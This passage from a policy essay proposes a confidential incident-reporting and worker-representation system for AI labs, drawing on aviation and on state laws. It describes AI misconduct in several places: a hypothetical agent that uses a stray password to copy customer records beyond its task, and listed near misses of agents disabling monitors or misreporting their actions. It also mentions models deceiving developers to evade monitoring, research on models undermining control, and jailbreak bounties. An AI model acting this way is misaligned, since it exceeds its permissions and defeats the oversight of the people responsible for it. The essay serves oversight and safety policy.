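Other users have gone to court because they want AI to improve faster. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow improvements to their models. They argue that subscribers pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the alleged agreement had not yet affected any product. The companies had not responded by early October.

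### Reporting a flaw from outside

In 2023 a group of researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. Security researchers have long given companies notice in this way, but outsiders who test AI models have had less protection. The artist Reid Southen, for example, lost his account with the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could reproduce scenes from films.

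*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI labs protect people who test their models in good faith and follow the labs' rules for disclosing what they find. A lab would promise not to sue these testers or close their accounts for this work, and testers whose accounts were closed anyway would have a fair way to appeal. This resembles the limited immunity that the FAA gives pilots, but it covers deliberate testing instead of honest mistakes. Much of the protection would have to come from the labs themselves. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a legal exemption for such research, partly because the main obstacles were the companies' own terms and account bans.

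*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, added a shared report form with fields for the system and version used, what happened, how to reproduce it, which policy it seems to violate and who could be harmed. It also proposed a coordination centre that would pass reports to every company likely to have the same flaw. A trick that works on one model often works on others, but a user who reports it to one lab today has no simple way to warn the rest.

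The labs already pay for some reports, but mostly about security:

- OpenAI opened a bug bounty in April 2023 that excluded problems with what its models say, and sent people to a separate form for those.
- Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 in August 2024 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many dangerous subjects.
- Google's AI bounty of October 2025 pays for attacks such as making an assistant unlock someone's door, but asks people to report bad answers through the product itself.

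In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounties for many companies, published a standard promise that they can adopt to protect good-faith AI testing.

It isn't clear that any of those three bounties would have rewarded someone for noticing that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. In that case, public ridicule worked within three days. A report form would help more with faults too dull or rare to spread on social media.

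### What the public databases receive

Anyone can also report to a public database. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020 and was modelled on those used in aviation. It accepts reports of any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and editors review each submission.

By 5 May 2024, the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and a similar collection, AIAAIC, held 905, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. NASA receives several times as many aviation reports in a month. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The most common sources were newspapers and technology sites, led by *The Guardian* with 143 reports. Reporting to both databases is voluntary, and neither offers anything in return.

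The databases are therefore more like an archive of news stories than a reporting scheme for operators. A journalist will write about a chatbot that gives a celebrity's fans false information, but probably not about an engineer who stopped an agent from deleting the wrong files, even though the databases accept near misses.

The editors have tried to find ways to accept more reports. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposes a second category, the "issue", for a danger that has not yet caused known harm. At least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints had been waiting because nobody had documented a case of mistaken identity. The paper also proposes grouping similar events as "variants" of one incident, because a chatbot can make the same mistake thousands of times and editors cannot investigate each one.

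Relying on the press also affects the entries' content. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, states that concern about psychological risks prompted OpenAI to discontinue GPT-4o. That may be partly true, but OpenAI's announcement gave other reasons. NASA's analysts can phone a pilot to clear up this kind of question, but there is no one to contact when an entry is summarised from news articles.

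### Raters and moderators

Paid raters differ from users because working with models is their job. They compare answers, check facts and label harmful text, usually for a contractor rather than the lab. Some of these contractors also employ content moderators, who decide what social media companies should remove.

Raters can see when the instructions for judging a model make no sense. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had told people rating the Gemini model to stop skipping questions outside their expertise. A rater with no medical training might therefore have to rate an answer about a rare heart condition and add a note saying they lacked the knowledge. Google said that such ratings did not directly change its algorithms and were only one of several sources of information. Even so, raters know which of their scores are guesses, which may not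 be clear to an engineer who sees only the scores.

Some GlobalLogic raters started organising with the Alphabet Workers Union. In August 2025 GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people working on Google's AI in at least two rounds, *Wired* reported on 15 September. Workers linked the dismissals to a dispute over pay and conditions. Two workers filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board. One alleged that the company had fired him for raising the subject of pay, and the other alleged that it had fired him for speaking up for himself and his colleagues.

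One dismissed rater said the company had told him only that the project was ramping down. GlobalLogic declined to comment to *Wired*. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. The dismissals probably went well beyond the organisers, which suggests that there was a business reason. *Wired* also saw documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train an AI system that could replace them. But a company with a real reason to cut jobs can still choose unfairly whom to cut, so the public evidence does not settle the dispute.

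A raters' union could bargain with GlobalLogic over pay or the time allowed for each task, but GlobalLogic does not decide how Google trains Gemini or when to release it. Raters are also easier to replace than pilots or leading AI researchers, and a contractor can move the work to another country.

Workers in those countries are organising too. On 1 May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked for contractors to Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Their main complaints included low pay and the psychological damage from reading and watching violent material. These ordinary union concerns also affect safety, because an exhausted moderator with seconds for each decision will make more mistakes.

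A confidential scheme for raters would have to protect users' privacy as well as the raters' jobs. Two ChatGPT users have sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading them about how private their chats were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They say outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. A rater who reported a dangerous answer might need to include the conversation that produced it, so whoever received the report would have to remove anything that identified either the user or the rater.

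## What a reporting and representation system for AI would need

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab asks an agent to find out why some software tests run slowly. The agent has permission to use one test server. It finds a password to the customer database in a configuration file, logs in, and starts copying records so that it can run the tests on realistic data. The engineer notices 20 minutes later, stops the agent and changes the password. No records leave the lab. She had put the password in the file for an earlier job and forgotten to delete it.

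Agents at other labs may well do the same thing, and other engineers forget passwords too. But reporting systems for AI are much less developed than NASA's. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, found that most countries had no legal duty to report AI incidents, no shared categories for them and no standard procedures. Several American states have since made reporting a legal duty, though for events much rarer and worse than this one.

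### What labs must already report

California's SB 53 requires labs to report "critical safety incidents". The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a lab loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
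- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

Only the last of the four categories can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The engineer's agent deceived nobody, so her lab has nothing to report. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same categories.

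| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| **Deadline for reporting** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if lives are in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Protects staff who raise concerns** | Yes, mainly safety staff | No | Yes |
| **Compulsory outside audit** | No | No | From January 2028 |

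New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protection and audits from the final version of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois was the first state to require audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Capitol News Illinois gives the Illinois law's reporting deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives its start dates.

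The laws in California and New York cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California encourages labs to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it. A lab that learns to train equally capable models with less computing power could therefore fall below the threshold, though a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

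*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes two reporting duties in the European Union. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office, and a code of practice explains how. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty, though lawmakers have postponed the main requirements for those systems. Both duties fall on companies and concern serious incidents, so neither gives the engineer a way to report her near miss.

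Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. A federal reporting duty could simplify compliance for the labs, because all three states let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead of their own. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois would also expect the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessments and audits.

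### Who may report, and what counts

The engineer should be able to report the incident without asking her lab. Contractors, paid raters and deployers' staff, such as a nurse whose note-taking software invents a symptom, should also be able to report incidents themselves. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report confidentially. That is a useful start, but state officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. Anyone using the form must also explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident, which the engineer cannot do.

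A near miss could be any event in which an AI system did something it had no permission to do, or tried to, and caused no serious harm. Staff would need examples, since hospital workers often fail to report harm because they don't recognise it as reportable. A short list might include an agent that:

- uses a password or account that nobody gave it for the task;
- reaches a system outside its job;
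- switches off or avoids a monitor;
- gives a false account of what it did.

A lab running thousands of agents could see many such events every day. If it sent them all, the receiver would struggle to learn from them, as English hospitals did after collecting millions of reports. Software can count the routine cases, while people should report those that surprised them or that the software missed. The engineer's case qualifies because she had not expected an agent working on slow tests to look for customer data.

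### A receiver that cannot punish anyone

The state offices that receive labs' reports are not neutral. California's can pass them to other parts of government. New York's must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These arrangements make sense for a company's compulsory reports, but an engineer would hesitate to report to these offices because a report could lead to penalties, which is also why pilots would not write to the FAA in 1975. A new federal regulator with the power to block models would have the same problem.

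The body that receives reports needs staff who understand AI agents, and it must have no power to fine a lab or end a career. In the United States, it could be part of NIST, the federal standards agency, or a university under government contract. Either way, the law would have to keep the reporter's name from both her employer and the regulators.

Rival labs have let one outside organisation examine them together. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not withheld anything important to its conclusions from publication. The exercise covered a single month, depended on the companies' consent, and was not a channel for reports from individual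 employees.

### Eight people knew

Say eight people knew what the engineer's agent did: the engineer, four teammates, their manager and two people in security. If the receiver removes the names but publishes an account that the lab recognises, a random guess about who reported it has a one in eight chance of being right. A manager can guess better than that, because he knows who was upset about it.

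The receiver could instead wait for similar cases at three other labs and publish all four together. If eight people knew about each case, a given detail could have come from any of 32 people.

That figure overstates the protection a bit. If the manager recognises the detail about customer records, he is back to eight suspects. And if an insider reported each of the four cases, four of the 32 people are reporters, so a manager who picks one of his own eight still has a one in eight chance of finding one. Pooling helps most when a lab cannot be sure that its own case is among the four. If agents have done the same thing at ten labs and people at only four reported it, there may be no reporter at the manager's lab.

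Pilots who file reports are much harder to identify than operators of AI systems would be. Crews stray from their assigned altitude often enough that one such report looks much like another. If NASA removes the airline, date and place, and 40,000 pilots could have written the report, a random guess has a one in 40,000 chance of naming the right pilot. Even pooling a hundred AI incidents would give only 800 possible sources, and it would delay the warning to other labs.

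### Immunity for the reporter

Since the engineer's lab may well work out who she is, she needs a promise that it will not punish her. Whistleblower laws in California and Illinois can protect people who disclose dangers or violations, but they do not excuse an honest mistake like a forgotten password. A suitable promise, written into law or a contract, might have these terms:

1. The lab may not discipline her for reporting, or for an honest mistake that she reports within ten days.
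2. Regulators may not use her report, or anything they derive from it, against her or the lab. They remain free to use evidence they find independently.
3. The promise does not cover crimes, deliberate violations, false reports or leaks to anyone other than the receiver.
4. The lab must still report critical safety incidents, whether or not an employee has reported the same event.

The second term is a concession to the labs. Without it, managers would have a good reason to discourage reporting, because any report could lead to a fine. The drawback is that a regulator might learn about a violation from the receiver's published findings but be unable to act until it found other evidence.

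A committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether a pilot's report qualifies for protection. An AI lab should not decide alone which reports qualify either, since it would be judging reports about its own failings.

### Finding out what the agent did

An analyst reads the engineer's report and phones her before destroying her contact details. The engineer explains that colleagues often leave passwords in files because the lab's approved password store takes days to grant access. The analyst learns about a common workaround without the engineer having to admit to a deliberate violation of her own.

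The analyst also needs the technical record, which is much harder to assemble for an agent than for an older AI system. For a chatbot, the question and the answer may be enough. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on advice from 23 experts, recommend describing an agent incident as a sequence of steps, with the messages, tools, permissions, memory and other agents involved. They focus mainly on outsiders attacking agents, but suggest that the same description could be used when the agent itself causes the incident.

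EU law requires high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since an attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory a little at a time. The rules also do not specify which of an agent's actions to record. Agents running in parallel may keep inconsistent clocks, which makes it hard to tell what happened first.

If the receiver asked a lab for one agent's log from one afternoon, the lab would know that somebody had made a report. The receiver could avoid this by regularly sampling logs from many teams, including some where nothing had happened. No such arrangement exists, but outside evaluators have recently gained enough access to labs to show how part of it might work.

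### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access to a lab similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Embedded assessors can also check whether the lab's monitors cover every place where agents run.

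Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR in October. Six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that the six can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove some sensitive findings.

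These terms are clearly better than the earlier ones. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic had the right to block the whole review or delete any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic deleted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its pre-publication review. But readers of a favourable review would have had to trust that Anthropic would not have blocked an unfavourable one.

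OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

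Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is a useful safeguard because readers should then be able to tell whether Apollo found no problems or was unable to look for them.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Sam Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short, but he praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

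Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to lab employees, some of whom work in the same building, and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR had already disclosed the ties. The terms Anthropic has since published do not resolve the last objection, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank supervisor has legal authority. The SAFE AI Act would deal with this by sending in government evaluators.

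Assessors can compare teams and question what managers tell them, but they cannot replace reports from staff. Some will be gone in six weeks, and they are unlikely to be watching when one engineer's agent opens the wrong database. They could work well with a reporting scheme, because the receiver could ask them to look into a type of failure across a lab without revealing that anyone there had reported it.

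### Warning the other labs

Once the analyst has checked the engineer's account, the receiver would send an alert to every lab and to big deployers that run agents. It might read: "Agents have used passwords found in files to reach systems outside their assigned task." It would leave out the database, the date and the type of test. Like NASA's alerts, it would describe the hazard without telling anyone how to fix it.

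The states' current plans are much slower. California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed from January 2027, and New York's must do so from January 2028. Both summaries contain only combined, anonymous information. They may help legislators, but a lab needs to hear about a problem like the passwords within days. Security researchers already give known software flaws public reference numbers so that everyone can track and fix them. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, how to tell whether a flaw in one agent also affects others is an open research question.

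### A duty to answer, and a seat for operators

Each lab should have to answer an alert in writing, perhaps within 30 days, or three days if the alert is urgent. The lab could adopt a fix, explain why the problem does not affect it, or decline to act and give its reasons. The receiver would publish a list of late answers and send refusals to a regulator that could order a change. No American state requires any of this. California's SB 53 requires officials to review a lab's incident report, but it does not require other labs to respond to what the officials learn.

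An existing agency could sometimes serve as the regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting harm from AI and suggested that existing agencies could act on many of the risks it revealed. For example, a medical device regulator could deal with the nurse's invented symptom. Few agencies would have similar authority over an agent that misbehaves inside a lab.

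At the engineer's lab, a review committee modelled on the airlines' would discuss her report, with one member from the lab, one from the regulator and one chosen by the operators. As at the airlines, the regulator's member would see the report but could not use it for enforcement. Suppose the committee recommends speeding up the password store, and the head of infrastructure says this must wait until spring. The operators' member, who knows that people will keep using files, asks the lab to stop agents from reading them in the meantime. The lab agrees. Without that member, the committee might have settled for reminding staff of the policy.

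No AI lab has such a committee. Legislators also seem not to have thought of operators as a group to consult. Under SB 53, the department that reviews the law's definitions must consider input from stakeholders "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". The department could also consult workers, but they are not on this list.

### Who would pay

The labs should fund the receiver through a compulsory levy. New York already requires large AI developers to share the cost of administering its AI law. If the receiver employed 30 people at a full cost of $300,000 each, it would need $9 million a year, or $1.5 million from each of six labs if they split it equally. Under California's and New York's laws, a developer is large once its annual revenue passes $500 million, so each share would be at most about 0.3 percent of a large developer's revenue.

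A levy is better than a contract between a lab and the receiver because the lab cannot cancel a levy after an embarrassing alert. Deployers could contribute once their staff were sending many reports. Labs should also give operators' representatives paid time for committee work, as the American Nurses Association recommended for nurses choosing needles. The representatives' organisation should pay its own legal and campaign costs from members' dues, so that it can oppose the labs without risking its funding.

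### A union, an association or elected representatives

Someone has to choose the operators' member and support them if managers object to what they say.

| | Union | Professional association | Elected safety representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who belongs** | Staff of one employer, usually | People at any lab, including contractors | Everyone in the workplace has a vote |
| **Main power** | Bargaining and strikes | Expertise and public statements | Inspecting, and stopping dangerous work |
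| **What it needs to start** | Enough support to win recognition | Willing members | A law, or the lab's agreement |
| **Main weakness** | May stop at one lab | Cannot compel a lab to do anything | The laws mostly cover danger to workers |

A union could make immunity part of a binding contract and defend the engineer if her lab broke it. But no leading AI lab has recognised a union, and staff may disagree about many things besides safety.

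Operators could form an association now. It could publish a standard for what permissions to give agents, as American anaesthetists did for monitoring patients, and nominate members for review committees at every lab. It would have to earn its influence, though, because a lab could ignore its standard and dismiss its members.

Safety representatives are common outside the United States. In Australia, workers elect them, and a trained representative can tell colleagues to stop work that exposes them to a serious and immediate risk. In Sweden, unions usually appoint them, and if the employer will not act, a representative can halt work that puts employees' lives or health in immediate and serious danger. The order stands until the government's work environment authority decides the matter.

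In the password case, a representative with the right to stop work could suspend every agent that might reach the customer database until the lab had changed its passwords, which might take an afternoon. Stopping the training of a new model would be far more expensive, and a representative could be wrong. The right should therefore be limited to a short list of dangers, such as an agent running without a working monitor, and any stoppage should expire after perhaps 48 hours unless an outside inspector extends it. Few governments have many inspectors who understand these systems and can arrive that quickly. A new law would also have to cover danger to the public, because a rogue agent is unlikely to hurt the engineers working with it.

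An association is probably the best place to start, because it needs nobody's permission and can include staff at all the labs. Elected representatives would give the association people with legal powers inside each lab. Where staff want a union, it could do both jobs and also bargain. At deployers such as hospitals, nurses' unions already exist and could take on this role now.

### Objections

Labs will worry that incident reports could reveal trade secrets, such as how they train their models or what they plan to release. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and a receiver could have similar protection. METR's work with four competing companies suggests that the problem is manageable. Most alerts would also need very little secret information. Other labs could learn from an incident in which an agent used a stray password without knowing what the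 company running the agent was testing.

Dangerous technical detail is harder to handle because a report explaining how an agent escaped its controls could help someone else's agent do the same. A central collection of such reports would attract hackers, and the experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted raised concerns about both leaks and attacks on the reporting system. The receiver should therefore store as little as it can. Labs could keep the full logs and give the receiver a digital fingerprint of each, which would show whether anyone had later altered the log. Alerts could go to the affected companies first and become public once those companies had fixed the flaw. Some reports would still be too dangerous to share widely, which would limit what others could learn from them.

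Companies might also capture the system, because they have the money and the experts, and analysts may hope to work for them. The levy reduces this risk, as would a ban on analysts holding shares in labs and a waiting period before they could join one. The operators' seat is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because lab employees often own shares in the company they are supposed to check. Each committee could therefore include someone from outside the industry, such as a representative of the people whose data the agent copied.

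Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and subscribers have already sued four AI companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down. In September, the sponsors of the three state laws asked the labs to negotiate a shared framework for pacing AI development, with independent checks (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Their request does not protect the labs from a lawsuit. A reporting system is much safer legally, because the labs would receive facts about a hazard and each would decide separately what to do. The receiver should keep prices, customers and release dates out of its alerts. To agree on when to stop training models, the labs would need legal advice and perhaps an exemption from Congress.

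Engineers' accounts are still needed even though machines already record what agents do. Logs are better for counting, and AI systems can read far more of them than people can. But an agent may interfere with the monitoring to avoid detection, and Apollo's research at OpenAI includes whether a model's written reasoning would reveal this. Somebody also has to act on the records. Before the 2025 collision near Washington, for example, radar had recorded thousands of close encounters between airliners and helicopters in the area.

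Airlines have had flight recorders for decades, but they still phone the crew to ask why something happened. Similarly, the engineer's log would show that her agent found a password in a file, but not that her colleagues leave passwords in files because using the approved store takes days.
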